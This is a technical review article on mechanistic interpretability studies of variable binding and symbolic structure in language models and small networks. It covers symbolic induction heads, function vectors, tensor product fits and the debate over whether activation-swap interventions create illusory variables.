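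Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the third item of an unfinished example. Their queries and keys encode each item's position within its example, so the heads attend to the third items of the earlier examples. They copy the mark "repeat of the first item" from those items as the value.

Retrieval heads in the later layers use that mark as their query. It matches the key at "ks", the first item of the last line. The value is the token itself, so the model outputs "ks". This works only if "ks" is already marked as a first item. Yang and colleagues assume that models add this mark in much the same way as the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt described.

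In an ABB prompt, the mark would be "repeat of the second item", and the retrieval heads would fetch "ixe". Renaming all the tokens changes what the symbol abstraction heads match and what the retrieval heads fetch, but the mark passed between them can stay the same. The mark would then be invariant to renaming, while the process as a whole is equivariant.

### Finding the heads

The team found the heads using the mediation score and the two kinds of prompt pair described earlier. To find heads that carry roles, they swapped between an ABA and an ABB prompt with the same tokens. To find retrieval heads, they kept the rule and exchanged only the last two tokens.

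Yang and colleagues averaged these scores over 20 prompts in an early version of their paper and over 200 in the conference version. The conference version also added a permutation test, which estimates how high the best of the model's 5,120 heads would score by chance, and kept only heads that scored higher. A small share of heads passed, and their effects appeared in the expected order. Swaps at the third item of each example had an effect in early layers. At the end of the prompt, swaps that changed the role worked in middle layers, and swaps that changed the token worked in later ones.

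The heads' attention patterns also matched their proposed functions. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. From the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attended to the third items of the examples, and retrieval heads attended to whichever item in the last line was the answer. The first two patterns were sharper in the second example than in the first.

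The ablations showed that the model needs all three kinds of head. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas starting with low-scoring heads did so only after almost every head in the model was removed.

### What the heads carry

Yang and colleagues next compared each kind of vector across prompts. A vector that represents a role should be similar in any two prompts where the role is the same, even if the tokens differ, while one that represents a token should be similar wherever the token is the same. The table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlate with each of these ideal patterns.

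| Heads | Vector | Correlation with role pattern | Correlation with token pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Queries | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| | Keys | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| | Values | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| | Outputs | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Values | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| | Outputs | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Queries | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| | Keys | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| | Values | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| | Outputs | 0.11 | 0.35 |

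Most of this fits the account. The keys of the symbol abstraction heads fit least well. According to the account, they should contain the tokens that the queries have to match, but their similarities follow the roles more closely than the tokens. Yang and colleagues describe the keys as a mixture of the two.

With ABA and ABB, the symbolic induction heads' queries and keys could contain either the place in the example or the role of the previous item. Four-item patterns such as AABA and ABCB separate the two. With these patterns, the queries had a correlation of 0.63 with place and 0.33 with the previous role, and the keys had correlations of 0.73 and 0.29. So these heads seem to look up the same place in earlier examples rather than follow the sequence of roles from one item to the next.

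It is harder to tell how abstract the roles are. In both ABA and ABB, A is always the first item and B the second, so a vector for "role A" at those positions could equally mean "first item". That would make it similar to the order-of-mention signals that models use to track people and objects. It is still a pointer that works for any token, but a task where the answer is always the first or second item can't show that models have more abstract variables. The swaps also can't distinguish the role of the next item from a label for the whole rule, because at the end of the prompt, "the next item repeats the first" and "this is an ABA problem" lead to the same answer.

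The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also retain some information about the tokens, but some directions in those outputs might still represent roles independently of the tokens. To check, the team trained a linear probe to distinguish ABA from ABB using the heads' outputs and tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. The probe was 98.6 per cent accurate for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent accurate for symbolic induction heads, which indicates that such directions exist. However, the swaps replaced whole outputs, so they don't show that the model uses only those directions.

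The quality of the role signal may affect whether the model answers correctly. For symbolic induction heads, the correlation with the role pattern was 0.63 on prompts the model got right and 0.49 on those it got wrong. The difference was smaller for symbol abstraction heads, at 0.52 against 0.47.

In the early version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three stages. They suggested that the leftover token information might explain why models, like people, reason better about some content than other content. The conference version leaves open whether the process is exact or approximate. Taylor Webb, a coauthor, later joined Griffiths and colleagues in arguing that symbolic systems describe the problems that minds and networks solve, while the networks approximate those systems.

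### Moving a role signal to other tokens

The paired prompts in these experiments contained the same tokens, so a successful swap doesn't show that a role signal computed from one set of tokens would work with another. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested this in three smaller models. Wessel gave each model an ABA prompt with one example, which is often not enough, and replaced the outputs of the model's symbolic induction heads with those from a ten-example prompt. The ten-example prompt either included the one-example prompt's tokens or shared none of them.

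| Model | Accuracy without a swap | Swap from a prompt with the same tokens | Swap from a prompt with no shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In Llama, the signal works equally well whichever tokens it comes from. This was also true when the prompt contained no examples, where accuracy rose from 2.5 per cent to 35.5 per cent with shared tokens and 38.5 per cent without. Changing the tokens removed about a third of the swap's benefit in Gemma and about half in Qwen, so part of their signal is specific to the tokens. The swap is better evidence than the probe because it shows how the signal affects the answer.

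Wessel also found that the number of examples has little effect on which heads are used. As the number of examples rose from one to ten, the score of Gemma's leading symbolic induction head on ABB prompts grew from 0.9 to 7.4.

A prompt such as "ks ^ ixe ^", with no examples, doesn't determine a rule. Gemma completed it in line with ABA only 1 per cent of the time. Copying in the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example ABA prompt raised this to 56 per cent. Copying them from an ABB prompt instead made the model give the ABB answer 72.5 per cent of the time. Some of this effect could arise because the retrieval heads' outputs already contain the answer, since the prompts shared their last two tokens. But copying only the retrieval heads' outputs gave 17.5 per cent for ABA and 42.5 per cent for ABB, so the symbolic induction heads must contribute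 too. Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit already in the model's weights.

The evidence for the symbol abstraction heads varies more across models. In prompts with one example, swapping only these heads raised accuracy on ABA by 30 points in Qwen and 22.5 in Llama, but by just 3 in Gemma.

### Other models and other kinds of rule

Yang and colleagues repeated their search for heads in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect and had all three kinds of head in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had heads that qualified as symbolic induction and retrieval heads, but very few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

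The team suggests that the mechanism may emerge only with enough parameters or training data. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest Gemma-2 has about 2 billion. The three-stage process is also not the only way to solve the task. According to *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, small transformers trained from scratch on similar patterns develop symbol abstraction heads but then apply the rule by rotating vectors in the residual stream.

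Two further tasks tested relations other than sameness. In letter-string analogies, one rule replaced the last letter with the next in the alphabet, turning "i j k" into "i j l", and the other replaced the first letter with the one before it, turning "j k l" into "i k l". After two examples, Llama-3.1-70B solved 99.2 per cent of the first kind and 82.0 per cent of the second. In verbal analogies, the model had to complete a pair such as "lazy :" with a synonym or "energetic :" with an antonym. It preferred the correct word to the one the other relation would give in 77.0 per cent of synonym problems and 88.4 per cent of antonym problems.

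The same three stages appeared in both tasks, but often with different heads. Scores for the symbolic induction heads correlated at 0.54 between ABA and ABB, and at 0.57 between the two letter-string rules. Between synonyms and antonyms the correlation was −0.63, so heads that mattered for one tended not to matter for the other. The symbol abstraction heads also had much weaker effects on synonyms and antonyms, with top scores of roughly 0.14 and 0.06, compared with about 0.5 for ABA and ABB.

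It is less clear that these heads represent roles at all. Turning "energetic : idle" into "energetic : active" only requires a signal that means "give a synonym", which names a task rather than a place in a structure. In the letter strings, the parts of the model that process each position separately had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. The model apparently fetches a letter and then changes it into the next or previous one. So the attention heads could pick out the right letter by its role, but the model would apply the alphabetical relation to the letter itself.

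### How they differ from ordinary induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Ann Smith" appears early in a text and "Ann" comes up again, the head predicts "Smith". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At first, the vector at "Smith" contains no information about the "Ann" before it. A head in an earlier layer copies "Ann" into the vector at "Smith", and a head in a later layer can then match the second "Ann" to that copy and retrieve "Smith".

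This doesn't solve the ABA prompt, because the prompt's last word, "ixe", has no earlier occurrence to match. If the head matched the separator "^" instead, it would find what followed earlier separators, such as "ilege" or "ptest", but never "ks". A symbolic induction head avoids the problem by predicting a role.

To see whether the same heads do both jobs, Yang and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended from a token to whatever had followed its earlier occurrence. Across all heads, this score correlated at only 0.11 with the symbolic induction score (0.13 in the early version). Different heads therefore seem to do the two jobs, but a few could still do both, since the correlation covers thousands of heads and most of them are irrelevant to either task.

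*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a simpler account of how models pick up patterns, in which ordinary induction heads can learn from the context what to attend to, helped by other heads that recognise which context applies. This could explain how models handle a lot of repetition without a separate mechanism for roles. But the experiments used repeated sequences, and the paper leaves open whether the circuit can handle abstract relations between tokens.

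### Are the role signals function vectors?

A function vector is a compact summary of a task that a model has picked up from examples. To compute one, researchers run the model on many prompts that show the task, such as giving antonyms, average the output of each of a few attention heads at the last position, and sum the averages. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

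To find the heads involved, Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples so that the model could no longer infer the rule. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much of the correct answer's probability this restored. This function-vector score correlated at 0.86 with the symbolic induction score (0.82 in the early version). At the third item of each example, it instead correlated with the symbol abstraction score, at 0.47. The team concluded that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same, and that symbol abstraction heads carry out part of the earlier computation.

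The 0.86 figure is less surprising than it looks because both scores measure how much a head at the last position affects the answer to ABA and ABB prompts. It doesn't show that the heads behind function vectors for other tasks also compute with roles.

Wessel tested the connection by adding a function vector for ABA to Gemma's residual stream, which raised accuracy without examples from 1 to 86 per cent. The vector achieved only 13 per cent when Wessel disabled the retrieval heads, but still achieved 65 per cent for ABA and 89 per cent for ABB when he disabled the symbolic induction heads instead. The vector can thus largely replace the symbolic induction heads, but the model still needs retrieval heads to turn the result into a token. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25, because accuracy was only 2 per cent at its original strength. The vector also combined the outputs of 29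 heads, many more than the seven symbolic induction heads it was meant to replace.

If the role signals are function vectors, they may be less abstract than they seem. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. Each relation appeared as open-ended questions in English, as open-ended questions in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended questions pointed in nearly unrelated directions to those from multiple-choice questions.

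One of their experiments gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model leaned towards the French translation. They then added a function vector for antonyms:

- A vector from English open questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- A vector from French questions raised the probability of the beginnings of French antonyms.
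- A vector from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation, regardless of format. The sum of these outputs, which they call a concept vector, raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever of the three formats it came from. In Llama-3.1-70B, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had no heads in common.

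Yang and colleagues require a symbol to stay the same when its content changes and to point to content stored elsewhere. Opiełka and colleagues argue that concept vectors meet both requirements, while function vectors store some of the content directly. If that is right, the heads that Yang and colleagues call symbolic may not meet those requirements.

But the concept vectors had little effect in prompts without examples, and when the team swapped outputs between formats, the function-vector heads were still the ones that changed the answer. The models contain a more abstract representation of the relation, but they don't seem to rely on it much to produce the answer.

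Changing the format is also different from renaming the tokens. The ABA prompts all had the same layout, and a signal could be identical for every set of tokens in that layout but different in another. Wessel's swaps between prompts with no shared tokens therefore test renaming more directly, and the signal passed this test fully in Llama and partly in Gemma and Qwen. Moving a role signal between ABA prompts with different layouts would show whether these rules also depend on format, but none of the three studies did this.

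## Can a network's vectors be rewritten as symbols in roles?

Feng and Steinhardt looked for a tag that links Ann to pie, and Yang and colleagues looked for a mark for the repeated item. A bolder hypothesis is that a network's whole vector encodes a structure of symbols, so that a short formula could replace it. The formula comes from the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in the late 1980s as a way for networks to represent symbolic structure.

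### Multiplying fillers by roles

Each symbol, or filler, has a vector f, and each role has a vector r. Multiplying them as f rᵀ gives a grid of numbers, with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The representation of the whole structure is the sum of these grids:

$$S = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}.$$

Suppose A = (1, 2) and B = (3, 1), the role "first" is (1, 0), and the role "second" is (0, 1). The sequences "A B" and "B A" are then

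$$S_{AB} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{BA} = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Simply adding the fillers would give (4, 3) for both. Adding the role vectors too wouldn't help, because A + first + B + second is the same sum as B + first + A + second. (Binding IDs are additive in this way, but they can work because the model keeps each word's vector at its own position.)

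Multiplying the grid by a role vector recovers the filler in that role:

$$S_{AB}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = A.$$

B drops out because the vectors for "first" and "second" are at right angles. If any symbol C with its own vector replaces A, the same multiplication returns C, as renaming invariance requires.

If we change "second" to (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1 but now overlaps with "first". The grid for "A B" then has the rows (2.8, 2.4) and (2.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by "first" gives (2.8, 2.6), which is A + 0.6B. This is closer to B than to A, so a network that picked the nearest symbol would get the wrong one. Multiplying the grid by (1, −0.75) instead gives exactly A, because that vector is at right angles to the new "second". Every role has such a vector if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum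 of the others. In two dimensions, at most two roles can be independent, so a third makes exact recovery impossible in general. If all items share one role vector, their order is lost.

### Fitting the formula to recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) whether recurrent networks learn such sums without being built to. In each network, an encoder compressed up to six digits into a single vector, and a decoder produced the answer from that vector. The team chose a set of roles, trained the formula to reproduce the encoder's vectors, and then gave the formula's vectors to the decoder without retraining the decoder. The table shows how often the decoder still got the whole answer right.

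| Task | Position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | Same role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the digits | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse them | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Alternate between the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sort them | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, the formula did about as well without positions as with them. One kind of network, which both read and wrote in both directions, matched none of the role schemes, though it also got only 83 per cent of the sequences right. McCoy and colleagues then tested four networks that other researchers had trained on English sentences. On most measures, giving every word the same role worked nearly as well as any other scheme. They suggested that networks learn structured vectors only when their task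 requires them.

### DISCOVER and language models

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the method to other networks, including language models, and named it DISCOVER. It approximates a network's vector E with

$$E \approx W\Bigl(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}\Bigr) + b.$$

W and b turn the grid into a vector of the right length, and can stretch, rotate and shift it. The researcher chooses the roles, and training finds the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that bring the formula's output closest to the network's vectors. The formula takes the input symbols directly, so it replaces everything the network does to encode them.

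The formula is quite restrictive. If roles are positions from the left, for example, the vectors for four lists of letters must satisfy

$$E(\text{Q M Z}) - E(\text{Q S}) + E(\text{V S}) = E(\text{V M Z}).$$

Nothing in an ordinary network's design forces its vectors to obey this.

The team first trained four kinds of small network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the formula's vectors led to the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other.

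They then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27b. The vector at a full stop can draw on the whole sentence before it, so they trained a separate small transformer to reconstruct the sentence from that vector, and then gave it the formula's vector instead. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", with the roles subject, verb and object, the transformer reconstructed every sentence correctly. For lists of nouns, defining each noun's role by its position from both ends worked well, while defining it by the preceding word worked much worse. Position also worked better than grammatical role for more complex sentences, so the vector at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order.

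Surprisingly, the formula's vectors often worked better than the originals. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the small transformer reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues think the model has a noisy version of the structure and the formula has a clean one. This is plausible, but the formula is given the correct words, so it could restore a word that the model's vector had lost. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the original vector contained everything in the formula's.

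A further experiment tested GPT-OSS on its own answers, without the separate transformer. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting English sentences, such as turning active into passive. The team replaced the vectors for the variable parts of the input in every layer. The best roles combined a word's place in the task with the place of the token whose vector contained it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the verb". With these roles, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks. Accuracy was lower when each token could encode only itself, or when every word had the same role. On the English tasks, however, roles based only on word position did nearly as well as the best roles.

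### Editing one symbol at a time

If a vector is a sum of filler-role pairs, we should be able to subtract one pair and add another. In the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the pair for 3 with the pair for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time in GPT-OSS. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

Some edits changed a role instead of a filler. Moving "polite" from the object to the subject made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives like this worked 98 per cent of the time when the task was to change past tense to present. In the Python programs, the team changed which variable a function received, and the model gave the output for the other variable in 96 of 100 cases. The variables were always called x and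 y, so this result doesn't show how the model handles unfamiliar names.

Editing a word's own vector was usually enough to make the model treat it as a different word. Moving a word also required editing the vectors of other tokens. This suggests that the model stores a word's identity mostly in that word's vector but spreads information about structure across the sentence.

The edits also helped to separate grammatical roles from word positions. An adjective can move from the fifth word to the eighth in both of these sentences:

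- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In the first sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase about the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase about the object. If the edits changed only position, each edit should work on both sentences. McCoy and colleagues made eight comparisons like this, and in all of them edits worked much worse on the sentence with the other structure. The model therefore uses more than word order, even though word order alone gave a fairly good fit.

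### Is the structure in the network or in the fit?

A scheme with more roles has more adjustable numbers, so it could fit better whether or not its roles are right. This can't fully explain the results, because some schemes with many roles did worse than schemes with few. In the small networks, a scheme based on neighbouring letters had 729 roles but did worse than the scheme based on both positions, which had 21. For the lists of nouns, a scheme with 301 roles did worse than one with 12. But in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the winning scheme had the most roles.

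A more serious problem is that the formula can turn into a lookup table. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, each pair gets its own cell in the grid, and W can assign any vector to that cell. With 26 letters and 21 roles, W can produce 546 unrelated vectors, so "A in first place" need not have anything in common with "A in second place".

McCoy and colleagues built a network whose encoder gave each filler-role pair a random vector and added the vectors up, and a transformer learned to decode the sum. DISCOVER fitted this network well. A good fit is therefore evidence that a network's vector is a sum with one part for each item, but not that each part splits into a filler and a role.

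To test for the split, the team fitted the formula without certain pairs of filler and role. For example, they left out every list with A in first place, though the network had been given such lists. If fillers and roles combine systematically, the formula can predict the missing pair from lists with A in other places and lists with other letters in first place. If they don't, it can only match the leftover letters to the leftover places by chance. With three missing pairs, there are 3! = 6 possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six.

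The formula failed completely on the network with random vectors once pairs were missing, but it succeeded on a comparison network whose encoder was a real tensor product. Results for most of the trained networks were well above the guessing rate, including those for the language models' full stops and five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exceptions were arithmetic and one of the small transformers.

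Success often depended on a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than it needed. In the tests used to set the penalty's strength, three language models scored 0 per cent without it on examples with five missing pairs, and 86 to 90 per cent with it. This shows how easily the ordinary fit becomes a lookup table. The need for a penalty doesn't undermine the positive results, because the penalty makes the formula less flexible but provides no information about the vectors the network uses for pairs left out of the fit.

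However, the test can't identify the exact scheme the network uses to combine roles and fillers in its vectors. Smolensky's formula, with W added, includes the other main proposals as special cases, so a good fit is compatible with any of them. A good fit also doesn't show that the network produces its vectors by multiplying other vectors.

A good fit to the formula also doesn't show that the network would handle a word in a new role, because the missing pairs were withheld only from the formula, not from the network. Networks trained with "hedgehog" only as a subject often make mistakes when it appears as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may arrange the vectors for familiar pairs systematically without giving the network a way to produce the right vector for a new one. If so, a network could fit the formula very well and still fail a role-reversal test.

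### Counting with and without a variable

Fitting can also make it hard to tell which variables a network has. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read a series of demonstration tokens (D) and then produce the same number of response tokens (R). For example, after "D D D T", where T is the signal to begin responding, a network should produce "R R R" and then an end token. The data contained no names for the numbers, which ran from 1 to 20, and the team left out 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training.

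Three programs could solve this:

- **Up-down.** Keep one count, raise it for each D, lower it for each R, and stop at zero.
- **Up-up.** Keep separate counts of Ds and Rs, and stop when they are equal.
- **Recomputing.** Store no count. At every step, look back at the whole sequence, add 1 for each D, subtract 1 for each R, and stop if the total is zero.

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to compare the networks with these programs. When the task had several kinds of demonstration token and a different token for responses, the up-down program was the best match for the recurrent networks. Swapping the count between two sequences usually made the network produce the number of responses that the program predicted. Single units were a poor guide to this behaviour. In one network with 20 units, two visibly followed the count, but swapping both gave the predicted behaviour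 only 39.9 per cent of the time.

Even the best match was approximate. Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, whereas a variable in a computer program would work equally well for 3 and 17. People show similar effects of size and distance when they compare numbers. The networks may do worse on large counts because they see them less often in training, since a network that counts to 17 also passes through 3. The data used to find the directions also contained more small numbers, so some of the errors may come from the method of finding them rather than from the network.

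When the task was changed slightly so that the demonstration and response tokens were the same, the GRUs, a type of recurrent network, still solved it, but neither the up-down nor the up-up program matched them well. Grant and colleagues wrote another program after looking at the network's states, but it predicted only 58.1 per cent of the outcomes.

The team then relaxed the search, which usually looks for directions at right angles to one another, to allow slanted directions as well. Both programs then scored above 95 per cent on the same networks, because their variables are closely related. The up-down count is the number of Ds minus the number of Rs, and a slanted direction can represent that difference. The relaxed search didn't make every program fit, since another reached only 72.2 per cent on one task and 89.4 per cent on the other. But it could no longer distinguish up-down from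 up-up, and an even more flexible mapping could lose more distinctions. The high scores do show that someone can control the network's behaviour through either set of variables.

Small transformers did not keep a running count. To do so, each position would have to read the count from the position before it and update it, which takes one layer per step, so a two-layer transformer can't do this for 20 steps. Grant and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the vector at the latest position, after the first layer, with one from another sequence. A recurrent network would continue from the other sequence's count, but the transformers continued with the original sequence 96.4 per cent of the time.

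The recomputing program predicted the outcomes of 80 per cent of swaps in these transformers. The team suspected that the transformers were also using a token's position as a clue to the count, so it trained others on sequences with meaningless tokens mixed in. This raised the figure to 93.5 per cent. The recurrent networks and the transformers were all more than 99 per cent accurate, but only the recurrent networks stored anything like a count.

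### Building the mechanism by hand

Instead of searching a trained network for symbols, one can construct a transformer that certainly has them. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, did this for tasks in which one example shows how to rearrange a string:

```
B C V D E   →  D E V B C
F G V J K L →  ?
```

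The answer is J K L V F G, because the pattern is "x V y becomes y V x". x and y can be strings of any length, so the network must find where each one begins and ends.

The residual stream at each symbol has separate parts for separate variables, including the symbol itself, the section it belongs to (such as the example's answer), and its field (here x, V or y). Each layer applies one rule of the form "if this condition holds, write that value". The match between a query and a key tests the condition, and the value vector supplies the value to write.

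Suppose the network has already produced J K L V. It finds V in the example's answer, where x comes next. It then goes to the new string, where x begins with F, and outputs F. For the next symbol it only needs to copy what followed F, as an induction head would, so it outputs G. The steps that produce F are roughly what Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction and retrieval heads do in trained models.

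The team wrote the rules in their own programming language and built software that translates them into the transformer's weights. They also proved that the language can express any computation a computer can perform. The transformer is slightly unusual because each head attends to exactly one position instead of a weighted mixture of positions.

This answers the old objection that networks can't process symbols in this way, but it leaves open whether training would produce such weights. Smolensky and colleagues say their work concerns "computability, and not learnability". Their experiments show that ordinary training can fail to teach a network something it could compute. They trained three small transformers on about 280,000 prompts like the one above, using pairs of lowercase letters as symbols. On new prompts of the same kind, accuracy was between 86 and almost 100 per cent, but it fell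 to between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent when the symbols were pairs of capital letters.

The capital-letter symbols had appeared in these transformers' training, but only in exercises where the network copied a single symbol, so this is close to a role-reversal test. The hand-built network can use any symbol in its vocabulary in any field, because its rules check only whether two symbols are the same.

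## How much does a successful intervention prove?

Most of the evidence for variable binding so far comes from interventions that changed a network's answer as predicted. These results can be misleading. For example, a slightly more flexible search made two rival programs fit the counting networks equally well. Interventions still provide evidence despite the objections below, but each objection calls for a check that many studies leave out.

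### A pathway the network does not normally use

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction along which a swap changes the output as the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass this test even if the network never uses it. Their example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden units and then an output:

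$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first also holds x, but its output weight is 0. The second has an output weight of 2, but its value is always 0.

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap that transfers x should change the output from 1 to 5.

- Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5.
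- Swapping the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
- Swapping the second unit changes nothing, because it is 0 in both vectors.
- Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The diagonal swap produces the predicted answer even though the third unit still holds 1. The first unit differs between the two inputs, so it determines how far the vector moves along the diagonal. That movement also changes the second unit, which affects the output but stays inactive on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the swap creates a variable instead of finding one.

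Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then name one of them again. If the sentence ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to retrieve the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8, which processes each position separately, contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal there anyway, and in the residual stream just after it.

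They measured what percentage of the right name's lead in logits each swap removed. A result above 100 per cent means the wrong name is ahead on average. They also repeated each swap after removing the part of the direction that later components ignore.

| What they swapped | Share of the lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
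| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found there | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward direction looks like the diagonal in the small network. It has an effect that the whole activation lacks, and most of that effect depends on a part of the direction that doesn't reach later components. The layer's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

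Testing on held-out inputs did not reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on names, objects, places and sentence templates that they had not used in the search, so whatever effect the dubious direction had also occurred with new names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the small network's output can be described equally well as 2h₂ + h₃ or as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃. For any real input x, the second form is x − x + x. The diagonal swap replaces the first of these three copies of x, changing it from 1 to 5, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this view, the swap has revealed something true about the network's geometry.

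Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the small example is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the diagonal with the third unit. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which are separate components. They find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer on a signal's path contains two real variables that happen to cancel.

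In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the check in the table. Applied to the third unit, which everybody considers genuine, the check removes the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that a swap along this remaining direction gives only 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the unit. But they don't rescale the direction to length one, as a normal swap requires. After rescaling, the hidden vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. They expect rescaling to make the drop larger, which is wrong in this example. The check still fails here, because the diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. Only one direction matters in a network with a single output, so the check can't distinguish good directions from bad ones there, although it can in a layer with hundreds of outputs.

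Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. GPT-2 gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, and swapping the feed-forward direction changed 4.2 per cent of answers, which they would call a failure to find anything. The 46.7 per cent figure measures how much of the right name's lead over the other name is removed, and it can be high even when no answers change. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead but doesn't change the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that moves half the lead is important.

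In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used a swap to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues observe that this supports no algorithm more interesting than "return the source's answer".

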